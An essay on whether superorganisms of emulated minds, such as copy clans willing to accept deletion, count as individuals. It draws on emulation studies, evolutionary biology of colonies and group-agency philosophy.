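# Should superorganisms made of many minds count as individuals with their own interests?

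## What is a superorganism of minds, and what does it mean to call it an individual?

A superorganism is a group of organisms or minds whose members serve the group's aims even when that means ceasing to exist. Biologists mostly apply the word to colonies of ants, termites and bees. Writers on the long-term future have borrowed it for a kind of society that does not yet exist, made up of brain emulations (software copies of human minds) that would accept deletion for a common aim. Such a society might act in so unified a way that an outsider would find it easier to deal with it as one being than as a crowd. Whether it would be one being, and whether things could go well or badly for it beyond how they go for its members, depends partly on how brains and software work and partly on what "individual" means.

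### Emulations and copy clans

An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe the basic steps: scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. Unlike a simulation, which need only match a system's outward results, an emulation in their sense must also match the internal causal steps that produce those results, at some chosen level of detail.

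They also give a formal version. A system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces outputs by a rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if its state also changes by f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow large, so no software could meet this strict test indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors need only stay below the level of noise already in the brain. The emulation would then do what the person might well have done.

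All of this assumes that at some scale between atoms and whole brains, finer detail stops mattering. Most of the experts at the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report guessed that this scale lies somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. According to the executive summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), reprinted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, neuroscientists are collecting enough data to emulate brains of under a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and larval zebrafish, but no experiment has yet recorded any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems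 claimed to have put a complete fruit fly emulation of more than 125,000 neurons into a virtual body. Eon based its brain model on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that every neuron in that model has the same parameters, and that the strength of each connection comes from the wiring map, multiplied by one constant that the researchers tuned by trial and error. A wiring map lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, and Mineault concludes that no one has uploaded a fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human simulation is likely "a few decades" away.

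If emulation worked, an emulated mind would be a stored file and a running process, and whoever controlled the hardware could handle it like other software. Saving its state would produce a complete record of the mind at one moment. Loading that record onto blank hardware would create a second mind with the same memories and habits, and the two minds' experiences would diverge from then on. An operator could pause a mind by halting its process, or delete it and reuse the hardware. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. He also expects emulations to be able to afford a backup every five minutes of their own time. In the book's *Introduction*, he predicts that at any given moment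 most emulations would be "spurs", copies that split off to do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

A copy clan (Hanson says simply "clan") is a set of emulations all copied from one original mind. Its members start out exactly alike, but an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that they are not all one person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has all his qualities. Chalmers would survive if someone killed the twin, and the twin's survival would be at best a consolation if someone killed Chalmers. By the same reasoning, a thousand fresh copies of one mind are a thousand minds, however hard it is to tell them apart. If the clan is also a single individual, something other than the likeness of its members must make it one.

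### From ant colonies to software

The idea that a group of organisms might itself be an organism is much older than the idea of emulation. In a lecture at Woods Hole in August 1910, the zoologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* defines an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, produces other systems like itself, and protects itself and usually its offspring. An ant colony does all of this as a unit, defending itself as a whole and generally resisting fusion with other colonies. The colony meets this definition whether or not the ants have any opinion about it. It also has a division like the one between an animal's reproductive cells and the rest of its body, since the queen and the winged males and females reproduce while the normally sterile workers forage, build and fight.

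When the members are emulations, their willingness to serve the group becomes central. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a paper for the Singularity Institute, Shulman (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are individually ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. For example, because human productivity varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction, a group could save a worker's state at her peak, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, delete the copy when it finished, and use the freed hardware for another fresh one. Copies who cared mainly about themselves would try to escape, while members of a superorganism would consent to deletion. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups whose members consented.

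Unlike Wheeler's colony, Shulman's group has no reproductive caste, because an operator can copy any member, but its members still sacrifice themselves. His definition does not depend on why they do so. One copy may think that deletion matters little to her as long as last night's backup carries on, much as people accept an evening they cannot remember. Another may think that deletion is death, and accept it as a soldier does. Both fit the definition, so two superorganisms could behave identically while their members held opposite views of what was happening to them.

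Later usage has loosened the requirement that members share an origin. The superorganism entry on the forum LessWrong, by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, includes groups made from scans of many different people as well as copies of one person. That seems right, because strangers can share an aim and die for it, though a common origin makes shared aims easier to secure. Shulman's definition also doesn't require the members to be conscious. He says that emulations could replace human workers whether or not we credit them with mental states.

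### Four things "individual" can mean

Calling a superorganism an individual can mean several things. It can mean that the superorganism is a unit of natural selection, which varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that selection can act on it as a whole. It can mean that the superorganism is an agent, which has beliefs and goals and acts on them. It can mean that the superorganism is a subject of experience, or phenomenally conscious, so that there is something it is like to be it, as Chalmers and most philosophers put it. Or it can mean that the superorganism is a moral patient, whose interests count morally for its own sake and not merely because someone else cares about them.

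A healthy adult human is an individual in all of these senses, which is probably why we use one word for them, but something can be an individual in one sense and not in another. Mules are almost always sterile, so they form no lineages for selection to shape and barely count as units of selection. Yet a mule with a stone in its hoof is in pain. It would be a mistake to infer that the mule cannot suffer because it will have no descendants, and the same mistake in reverse to infer that an ant colony has feelings because it reproduces as a unit.

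Sandberg and Bostrom similarly distinguish between achievements for a single emulation. It might be able to fill a human job, have the kind of experiences the original brain would have had, or count as a continuation of the original person. Employers could check its job performance. The other two achievements depend on philosophical criteria that Sandberg and Bostrom admit are poorly understood and hard to turn into tests.

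### Functionalism

Most arguments that software could have a mind rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is roughly the state that bodily damage tends to cause and that in turn causes wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. As Chalmers describes the debate, the main opponents are biological theorists, who hold that only biological systems can be conscious.

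Chalmers thinks the functionalists are closer to the truth. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the old ones did, so that her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have ended it, which is very hard to believe. If it faded slowly, at some stage she would have lost much of her experience while functioning normally and sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that consciousness most likely persists to the end. The argument assumes that artificial parts could duplicate what neurons do, which is an open empirical question.

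Functionalism also allows for group minds. If the material does not matter, there is no obvious reason why the parts of a mind could not be whole people. But the replacement argument supports consciousness in groups much less than in emulations, because it applies to systems that copy a brain's organisation part by part, and a thousand people exchanging messages do not do that. A functionalist who believes in group minds still has to show that the group has the right kind of organisation.

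### Goals and interests

A moral patient needs interests, and it is easy to mistake goals for them. A goal is something a being pursues. An interest is something that makes the being's own existence go better or worse. People tend to pursue what is good for them, so goals and interests often coincide, but a baby at a clinic has a considerable interest in vaccination and no goal except to get away from the needle. It can go the other way too. Suppose a woman campaigns to save a wood on another continent, loses touch with the campaign, and dies without hearing that the wood survived. She had a goal and the world met it. It is much less clear that her own life went any better. (Some philosophers say that it did, because they think a good life consists in the fulfilment of one's desires. For them the gap is narrower.)

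Shulman's shared aims are goals, which a group might achieve without benefiting. A copy clan might set out to design a reactor, keep working through ten thousand deletions of its copies, and finish the design, and it could still be unclear whether anything good had happened to the clan. Ordinary talk about "the company's interests" tends to hide this difficulty because the phrase usually means the company's goals or its owners' interests.

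### Three cases

Case A is an engineering company of 1,000 different people. They talk, write to one another and hold meetings. The company owns property and makes plans that outlast any employee's time there. Its staff have lives outside work and can resign. Hardly any of them would die for the firm, so it is not a superorganism.

Case B is a copy clan of 1,000 copies of one engineer. Like the staff in case A, the copies cooperate by exchanging messages, and each can learn another's thoughts only from what that copy chooses to send. Unless stated otherwise, each would accept deletion if the project required it, so the clan meets Shulman's definition. Case B therefore differs from case A in how alike the members are and how much they are willing to give up.

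Case C is 1,000 emulations with direct connections between their simulated brains. Activity in one brain drives activity in another without speech or text, much as nerve fibres carry signals between the two halves of an ordinary brain. Hanson describes a mild form of this, in which emulations read the surface of one another's minds by setting matching brain areas to matching states. The emulations in case C may be copies of one person or of many, and they may or may not be willing to die for one another. The connections can carry so few signals that the group would look much like case B, or as many as the connections within a single brain.

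## What turns many organisms into one in biology?

The cells of a mouse descend from single-celled ancestors that lived and reproduced on their own. Groups of such cells eventually evolved into animals, and evolutionary biologists have tried to explain what had to change for this to happen. Wheeler judged an ant colony by what it does as a unit. His successors also ask whether natural selection still acts on the members separately, because members that compete with one another tend to break up the group. Some of the conditions they propose for a group to count as an individual are precise enough to test on a clan of copied minds.

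### Major transitions

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that several times in the history of life, things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, separate genomes came together in the complex cell, cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. *Human societal development* calls what such a transition produces a new individual, and reports that since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that human society is turning into one.

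In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, the biologists Queller and Strassmann (2016) distinguish two kinds of transition from many organisms to one. In a fraternal transition, the partners are kin, as in a body or an ant colony, and some can give up reproducing because their relatives pass on the same genes. In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unlike, as when the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria began living inside other cells, and each partner has to keep reproducing. Partnerships between species are very common, but few have become organisms. Case B, the clan of 1,000 copies of one engineer, resembles a fraternal group. A superorganism built from scans of many different people would be closer to an egalitarian one.

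### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton argued in 1964 that sterile workers can evolve, even though they have no offspring, because the relatives they help can pass on the gene for helping. By Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and c is the number the helper gives up.

In *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), Andy Gardner derives Hamilton's rule by regression. A heritable trait spreads if individuals with more of it also leave more surviving offspring. For a helping trait, that association has two parts. An individual's own trait changes her reproduction by −c, and her partner's trait changes it by b, which is multiplied by r, the degree to which partners' traits are associated. The total is rb − c, so the trait spreads when rb > c.

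Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that a gene in one relative has a copy in another through recent common descent. Human parents each pass on half their genes at random, so full siblings have r = 0.5, and helping a sibling spreads only if the benefit to the sibling, b, is more than twice the cost to the helper, c. For giving up one's life to spread, it would have to save more than two siblings.

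Honeybee full sisters are more closely related because males hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so all of a male's sperm carry the same genes. A worker therefore shares all the genes she got from her father with her full sister, and each gene she got from her mother has an even chance of being shared. That gives r = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, so helping a full sister spreads when b is more than one and a third times c. Between clones r = 1, so helping spreads whenever b is greater than c.

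A worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters but only 0.25 to her brothers, so it averages 0.5 across siblings, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring. This average undercuts the earlier idea that the 0.75 figure explains why so many colonies are made of sisters. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with obligately sterile workers have arisen only where a single female founded the colony after mating with a single male. Under that arrangement, a worker passes on as many genes by raising a sibling as by raising a daughter, so even a small advantage in efficiency favours staying at home.

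### High cooperation and low conflict

Relatedness helps explain why members cooperate, but an organism can also be defined by how its members behave. In *Beyond society* (2009), Queller and Strassmann define it as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. They found that many familiar features of organisms are not essential, including physical contact between the parts, descent from a single cell, close relatedness, and even membership of one species. On this definition, it would not matter that a clan's members ran in different data centres.

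Queller and Strassmann treat cooperation and conflict as separate axes. In the slides for their *What is an organism?*, human societies have high cooperation and high conflict. Ordinary aphids in a clone are genetically identical and hardly get in one another's way, but they also do little for one another, so the clone is low in both. A honeybee colony counts as an organism because it has high cooperation and low conflict.

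Case A, the engineering company, belongs with the human societies. Case B may or may not be an organism. A thousand copies of an engineer working for unrelated firms would be like the aphids, and they would have to start working together before they formed an organism. Close interaction is also not enough if the parties work against each other. Malaria parasites and their hosts affect each other's physiology in many ways, but Queller and Strassmann do not count them as one organism, because each is adapted to thwart the other.

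The definition gives no threshold for how little conflict is enough. *Contextual organismality* objects that placing a group at one point on such a chart treats its unity as fixed, when ecological processes can strengthen or dissolve it. The objection is fair, and it applies with some force to copies, because they are most alike when they start.

### When selection acts only on the group

A stricter test comes from Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009). They ask when biologists may treat a group as if it were an agent trying to maximise its own reproductive success, as they already do with single animals. Their starting point is an equation by George Price, which splits the change that selection produces into two parts:

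expected change in p = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is a score for the relevant genes of member j in group i, and wᵢⱼ is that member's expected number of surviving offspring. pᵢ and wᵢ are the averages for group i. The first covariance measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them, where a member can gain at its neighbours' expense.

A covariance is zero if either of its quantities does not vary, so there are two ways to eliminate selection within a group. The members can all be clones, so that p does not vary among them, or something can give them all the same expected reproductive success, so that w does not vary. Gardner and Grafen call the second case full repression of competition.

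They then check six mathematical links between selection and the idea of the group as an agent. For example, no rare new gene can spread if every group is already doing as well as it can, but some rare gene can spread if all groups are doing equally badly. All six links hold for clonal groups. Only four hold under full repression of competition, because a better way of running the group may need a particular mixture of genes, and individuals carrying that mixture may not end up together. None hold if unlike members are free to compete.

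Gardner and Grafen conclude that a sterile caste is neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clonal group qualifies even if every member can breed, and sterile workers may still conflict with their queen over how many males to raise. This removes one possible objection to case B, which has nothing like a queen. However, Twyman and Gardner (2026) point out in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* that the 2009 model leaves out the division between queens and workers that Wheeler's colonies are known for. When they add one breeding queen and sterile workers to the model, all six links hold, but if the workers' genes influence what the colony does, the workers must be at least slightly related to the queen. All six links fail if workers lay eggs or several queens breed.

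Hardly any real colony fully meets that standard. Twyman and Gardner say that complete monopoly by a single queen is known only in some stingless bees and some ants. Gardner and Grafen accept that selection within groups never quite vanishes, and recommend using the superorganism idea where that selection has negligible effects. Biologists make a similar allowance for single animals, whose genes do not always cooperate perfectly either.

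### What holds bodies and colonies together

In an animal, the main safeguard is that development starts from one cell. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of human cells in a person at 30 trillion, which takes about 45 rounds of doubling to reach from a fertilised egg. Errors in copying DNA accumulate along the way, and some lead to cancers, which are lines of cells that multiply at the body's expense. But the next generation starts again from one cell, so relatedness returns to 1 and most cancers die with the body they arose in. One exception is a facial cancer that spreads between Tasmanian devils, so its cells outlive the animal they came from.

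Honeybee colonies have no such bottleneck, and today's queens mate with more than one male. Suppose a queen has mated with ten males, who each fathered a tenth of her workers. Two workers then have a one in ten chance of sharing a father, and average relatedness between them falls to (0.1 × 0.75) + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.3. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. If close kinship were all that prevented conflict, we would expect a colony like this to have a lot of it.

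Honeybee workers rarely produce sons because other workers eat their eggs, a behavior called worker policing. A worker shares 0.25 of her genes with a son of the queen, 0.375 with a full sister's son and 0.125 with a half-sister's son. If the queen has mated with ten males, the average for other workers' sons is 0.15, so a worker spreads more of her own genes by policing, so that the colony raises the queen's sons instead. If the queen has mated with only one male, a worker would do better to spare her nephews, and with two the choice makes no difference. Kirk Visscher estimated in 1989 that only about one in a thousand males in colonies with a queen is a worker's son. Gardner and Grafen therefore describe repression of competition in honeybees as almost complete. They add that policing cannot itself be an adaptation of the colony, since the colony only becomes a superorganism once policing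 or something like it is in place.

Colonies also need ways to act together, and the best-studied example is how a honeybee swarm chooses a nest. When a colony splits, the old queen leaves with roughly ten thousand workers, who hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for hollow trees. A returning scout performs a waggle dance that indicates the direction and distance of the site she has found, and she dances longer if the site is good. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site themselves and may dance for it too. Thomas Seeley and colleagues showed in 2012 that scouts also give stop signals. When a swarm had two identical nest boxes to choose from, scouts from one box butted dancers for the other while making a short beep, and a dancer who received enough of these signals stopped dancing. In their mathematical model, this mutual inhibition keeps a swarm from getting stuck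 between two equally good sites. Once about twenty or thirty scouts are present at one site, they go back and rouse the swarm to fly.

A swarm of bees can choose a good nest site without any one bee comparing the sites. Seeley and colleagues liken the scouts to populations of neurons that inhibit one another while a brain makes a decision.

### What carries over to copied engineers

Gardner's version of Hamilton's rule requires only heritable traits and a measure, r, of how far partners share them, so the "genes" can be anything that copying passes on. Members of a new clan share every trait, so r = 1. Willingness to accept deletion could therefore spread among clans whenever it led to more copies than it eliminated. Selection within a new clan would have no effect at first, because its members would have no heritable differences.

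But Hamilton's rule predicts which traits will spread over many rounds of reproduction, not what a newly scanned engineer is willing to do. Her motives evolved among people whose closest relatives were usually parents, children and siblings, and copying her does not change those motives. Identical twins also have r = 1, and most would not die to advance their twin's career. If the copies in case B accept deletion, it must be because someone chose to scan an engineer disposed to accept it, because of what she believes about survival, or because more compliant clans outcompeted others over a long history.

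Inheritance also works differently. What a worker bee learns does not enter the queen's eggs, whereas everything an emulation has learned is in her saved file and goes into every copy made from it. Suppose one copy spends a year on a lonely assignment and comes to care more about her own continuation. If an operator copies her, the new copies will too, and the clan will contain a heritable difference for selection to act on. Even microbes that start out identical can diverge. *Community First Theory* describes a population of genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, whose cells came to behave differently and showed what the paper calls conflicts of informational interest.

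A clan could limit drift among its members by always making new copies from one old file, much like the single-cell bottleneck. The new copies would lack anything earlier copies had learned since that file was saved. Shulman's proposal to restart a worker repeatedly from her peak state has this effect, though its purpose was to raise productivity.

Alternatively, a clan could rely on something like policing. If the operators alone decide who is copied, and give every member the same chance, competition for copies within the group ends even among members who have diverged, and could end among strangers too. The difficulty Gardner and Grafen raised with policed groups of unlike members was that the right mixture might never assemble. Twyman and Gardner suggest that this difficulty disappears if a new kind of group can arrive fully formed, for instance by migration. Emulations may have an advantage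 over insects here, because an operator could save an entire team of different people and start a second copy of it.

None of this requires the members to be deeply alike, and human groups already achieve some of it without close kinship. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, argues that culture makes members of a group similar where genes do not, that shame, guilt and punishment restrain cheats, and that outside threats bring these tendencies out. Her evidence concerns people who temporarily identify strongly with a group, which is much less than case B assumes.

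### Individuality as information

The tests so far all depend on reproduction or adaptation, which suits animals better than firms or cultures. Krakauer and colleagues propose a rival account on which an individual is whatever carries information about itself from its past into its future. They draw on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy H of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its state is: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between two variables S and R is

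I(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S,R)

where H(S,R) is the entropy of the pair. If two fair coins always match, the pair has an entropy of 1 bit and the mutual information is 1. If they are independent, the pair has an entropy of 2 bits and the mutual information is 0.

Krakauer and colleagues look for individuals by measuring how much information a collection of parts carries forward from its current state to its state a moment later. They take an amount close to the maximum as evidence of individuality. A stone scores poorly because its state hardly varies, so there is little information to carry. They then ask how much of the later state depends on the environment, and use this to distinguish organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* puts the test in terms of prediction: a set of parts is an individual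 if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything more makes the prediction worse.

On this account, individuality comes in degrees, can occur at any level, and can be nested, so a colony and an ant in it can both be individuals. Its standard is also much easier to meet. The company in case A has records, plans and routines that outlast its staff, so it might count as an individual to a fair degree even though it does not reproduce and its employees quarrel. A person together with her gut microbes might also count, whereas Queller and Strassmann exclude that combination because nothing sufficiently controls the conflict between host and microbes. So might a host and its malaria parasites, since their combined state might predict their joint future better than the state of either alone. Anyone who thinks that an individual's parts must work towards a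 common end will find this account too generous.

Copies pose a further difficulty. If a thousand copies receive the same inputs, the state of any one can be used to predict the others' later states very accurately, even if they never exchange signals. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) starts from this problem. Two exact copies have the same content, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart, but changing one need not change the other. Doubrovinski's test, worked out for simple grid-based computer models, is to alter one region and measure how many bits of information about the alteration later appear elsewhere. Two regions count as separate if, for most possible alterations to one, almost no information about the alteration later appears in the other.

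This is more useful for emulations than a measure of similarity. In case B, changing one engineer's thoughts affects the others only through the messages she sends. In case C, where activity in one simulated brain directly drives activity in another, a change could spread through the whole group in moments. There may still be no sharp line between the two cases, since Doubrovinski's test needs a threshold and a talkative clan could exceed a low one.

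### One organism, possibly no subject

A honeybee colony counts as an individual on most of these accounts, and none of them mentions experience. Gardner and Grafen's agent is a mathematical device in which a group's traits represent a strategy and its reproductive success represents a goal.

Biologists' use of the word "interests" can obscure the difference between spreading an organism's genes and making its life go better. They say that a policing worker acts in her genetic interests, and *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* notes that such language already attributes purposes to organisms. But the phrase need only mean that her behaviour increases the number of copies of certain genes. Eating her half-sister's egg may do nothing to improve her own life.

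Some philosophers have asked whether groups of insects could be conscious. The evolutionary theory of colonies would not settle this question, because a colony could be just as well adapted and just as free of internal competition whether the colony itself had experiences, only its individual bees did, or neither did.

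## When does a group count as a single agent?

Biologists can treat a honeybee colony as an agent because natural selection has shaped it to act as though it were trying to reproduce. A firm has no such history, and neither would a clan of minds newly copied from an engineer. Yet people routinely explain a firm's actions by what it wants and believes. They say, for example, that it cut its prices because it expected a rival to enter the market, and they make plans that depend on such explanations. Philosophers disagree about whether these explanations are ever literally true, and about what a group must be like for them to be true.

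### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

The most influential account comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They first ask what makes anything an agent, then whether groups qualify. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they give three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency: representational states, such as beliefs; motivational states, such as desires; and a capacity to process these states and act on them. Their examples of groups that can meet the conditions include companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities.

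Suppose the engineering company in case A believes that one of its bridges is unsafe. The belief consists partly in a report the board has accepted and partly in what the company then does: it closes the bridge, warns its insurers and sets money aside for repairs. Its goals show up similarly in its charter and budgets. Anyone who accepts functionalism about human beliefs will find it hard to reject this description just because the belief is spread across files and people.

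A group needs more than a shared purpose to count as an agent. Passers-by who lift a car off a trapped cyclist act together for one end, but they have no way of settling what they think, as a group, about anything else. An agent has to keep pursuing its goals as circumstances change, so its beliefs at different times need to fit together. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) gives the example of a system that believes p and learns that p implies q. It must either come to believe q or give up one of the other beliefs. People often fail at this, so Pettit asks only that a system manage it within feasible limits and under favourable conditions. This can be difficult for a group even when every member is perfectly consistent.

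### When consistent members make an inconsistent group

Three judges hear a negligence case. Let p be the claim that the defendant's negligence caused the harm, and q the claim that the defendant had a duty of care. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if both are true. The judges vote as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
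| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but if the court adopts the majority view on each question, it holds that p is true, that q is true, and that "p and q" is false. This happens because different majorities support p and q, and only Judge 3 is in both. The same thing can happen in larger groups. If 400 members of a clan of 1,000 accept only p, 350 accept only q and 250 accept both, then p wins with 650 votes, q wins with 600, and "p and q" loses 750 to 250.

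The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts, and Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma. Requiring a larger majority does not easily solve it. Suppose a court acts only on majorities of more than two-thirds. If more than two-thirds of the judges accept p and more than two-thirds accept q, then more than a third must accept both, so fewer than two-thirds can reject "p and q". This removes the contradiction, but the court may still accept p and accept q while having no view on whether both are true. To rule that out as well, it would have to require unanimity, which Pettit says would leave groups unable to agree on many pressing questions.

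List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments while meeting three conditions. The procedure must work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition in the same way, based only on what members think about that proposition.

A court can repair its inconsistency by voting only on p and q and deducing the verdict from the results. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think otherwise. Or it could keep the verdict of "not liable" and overrule the majority on one of the premises. Either way, the court holds a view that most of its members reject. Its members still determine all its judgments, because if we replicated their judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure, we would replicate the court's judgments too. But the court's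 view on one question can depend on its members' views on other questions.

Pettit's example of a company owned by its workers is more extreme. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, but each claim still has a majority of two to one. If the chair takes votes on the three claims and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the pay rise. When the chair announces the decision, the group has an intention that no member yet has.

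Pettit argues that a group's past decisions become premises for later ones, whether or not anyone planned it. This is his answer to the objection that groups seldom vote on premises, since members often support a policy for different reasons. A political party might vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to increase defence spending, and then have to decide in September whether to increase other spending. Even if every member has a consistent budget in mind, a majority may vote for an increase that the earlier decisions leave no money for. A party that regularly did this would lose the respect of its followers and of everyone else. By contrast, if a poll found that the public wanted lower taxes and more spending on everything, nobody would accuse the public of breaking a commitment.

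Pettit thinks that being answerable in this way makes the party a person as well as an agent, though he describes such persons as "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They perceive and remember only through their members, make all-or-nothing judgments, and have views only on matters connected with their purposes.

On this account, the company in case A is an agent to the extent that its managers reconcile new decisions with old ones, and most companies try to. In case B, copies made a minute ago agree about everything, so the clan's view on any question is every member's view and the dilemma can't arise. It becomes possible once the copies have worked on different parts of a reactor and learned different things. If the clan then has no way to reconcile its judgments, it is 1,000 agents rather than one, however willing they are to accept deletion for the clan. In case C,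 if the connections are rich enough, there may be no separate votes to combine. The group's consistency would then depend on how activity in the joined brains settles down, and wouldn't require anyone to have adopted a rule.

### Is talk of group agents only shorthand?

Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that when we attribute a belief or an intention to a group, we are only describing its members. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. The worker-owned company is a counterexample to this simple version, because it intends to give up the pay rise even though doing so lacks majority support among its workers.

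A more careful sceptic would say that the company's intention is shorthand for how each worker voted on the three claims, together with their agreement to accept the result. Pettit agrees that these facts determine what the group thinks, so the dispute is about whether we lose anything by leaving the group out of the explanation. List thinks we do. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports his view that social scientists represent firms, courts and states as goal-directed agents, and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) challenges this realist view of groups and raises the possibility that group agency is a fiction.

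"Could not otherwise" is a strong claim, and strategic voting casts doubt on it. Judge 1 thinks that the defendant had no duty of care and so should not be liable. If the court votes only on the premises, she can get the verdict she favours by also voting against p, the claim that the defendant caused the harm, even though she believes it. That claim then fails by two votes to one. The court's judgments are consistent, but to explain why it "believes" that the defendant did no harm, we have to look at why Judge 1 voted as she did. Copies of one engineer could also be tempted to vote strategically if they had come to disagree about whether a reactor was safe, even if all of them wanted a safe one.

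This suggests that explanations in terms of the group's beliefs work well only while members mostly vote sincerely, but it doesn't show that group agents are fictions. A tumour or a drug can explain some human decisions better than the person's reasons do, and we don't conclude that people have no reasons.

Another objection is that groups do not literally have intentions. According to Fourie, Manuel Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. On his view, each member has a conscious mind in which intentions can exist, whereas the corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense. A functionalist would deny that intentions require consciousness, and whether a group could be conscious is a separate question. But even if Velasquez is right, someone negotiating with a well-organised clan would still do best to find out what the clan as a whole was trying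 to achieve.

### Persons who do not match human bodies

Pettit adds group persons to the human ones we already recognise. The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks we were wrong to assume that each human being is one person. In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) argues that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a rational point of view. A point of view in her sense is a set of thoughts that properly belong together as the basis for a single process of deliberation. A review of the book in *Metapsychology* contrasts this with John Locke's theory, in which consciousness unifies a person.

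It follows that several human beings can make up one person. Suppose four engineers design a pump together and treat every test result and objection as something all four must take into account in deciding what to build. If they are committed to resolving every conflict that turns up, their deliberation about the pump belongs to a single agent. It also follows that one human being can be more than one person. Suppose a spy lives under two identities, each with its own projects, and never weighs one identity's projects against the other's. If each identity is committed to its own unity, two persons share one body. Being muddled would not be enough, since a muddled person may still be committed to sorting herself out.

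Rovane also thinks that joining a group agent changes its members. *Group Agency and Individualism* (Rovane 2014) argues that some of the thoughts in each member's brain come to belong to the group's point of view, leaving a point of view smaller than a whole human being's. She concludes that there are no "natural persons", because every agent, including one that coincides with a human body, is a product of effort and will. This is her main disagreement with List and Pettit, who hold that human beings remain individual agents whatever groups they join.

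Pettit defended the priority of human persons in his 2003 essay. He argued that when Jones can act either for her company or for herself, the choice always belongs to Jones herself. People usually control which groups they join and leave, and others call on Jones herself to do her part and congratulate her when she does it. Pettit added that when two people's reasons conflict and neither can persuade the other, they can compete or toss a coin, but we cannot picture Jones and her company doing that inside one head.

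Pettit's point about entering and leaving a group is weaker for emulations. A copy that an operator creates on Monday and deletes on Friday never chose to join the clan and may be unable to leave. But Shulman's definition of a superorganism requires members who are individually ready to sacrifice themselves, which seems to assume something like Pettit's view. If a clan became as unified as Rovane's theory allows, its members might no longer be separate agents who could consent.

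It would be a very unified clan, though. An engineer who gives herself over to the pump project presumably still decides when to go to bed. Rovane can accept this, since she expects the engineer to keep a smaller point of view alongside the group's. It is harder to say how much of a person's thinking has to go over to the group before we should call her a part of it rather than a member, and I doubt that Rovane's theory gives a precise answer.

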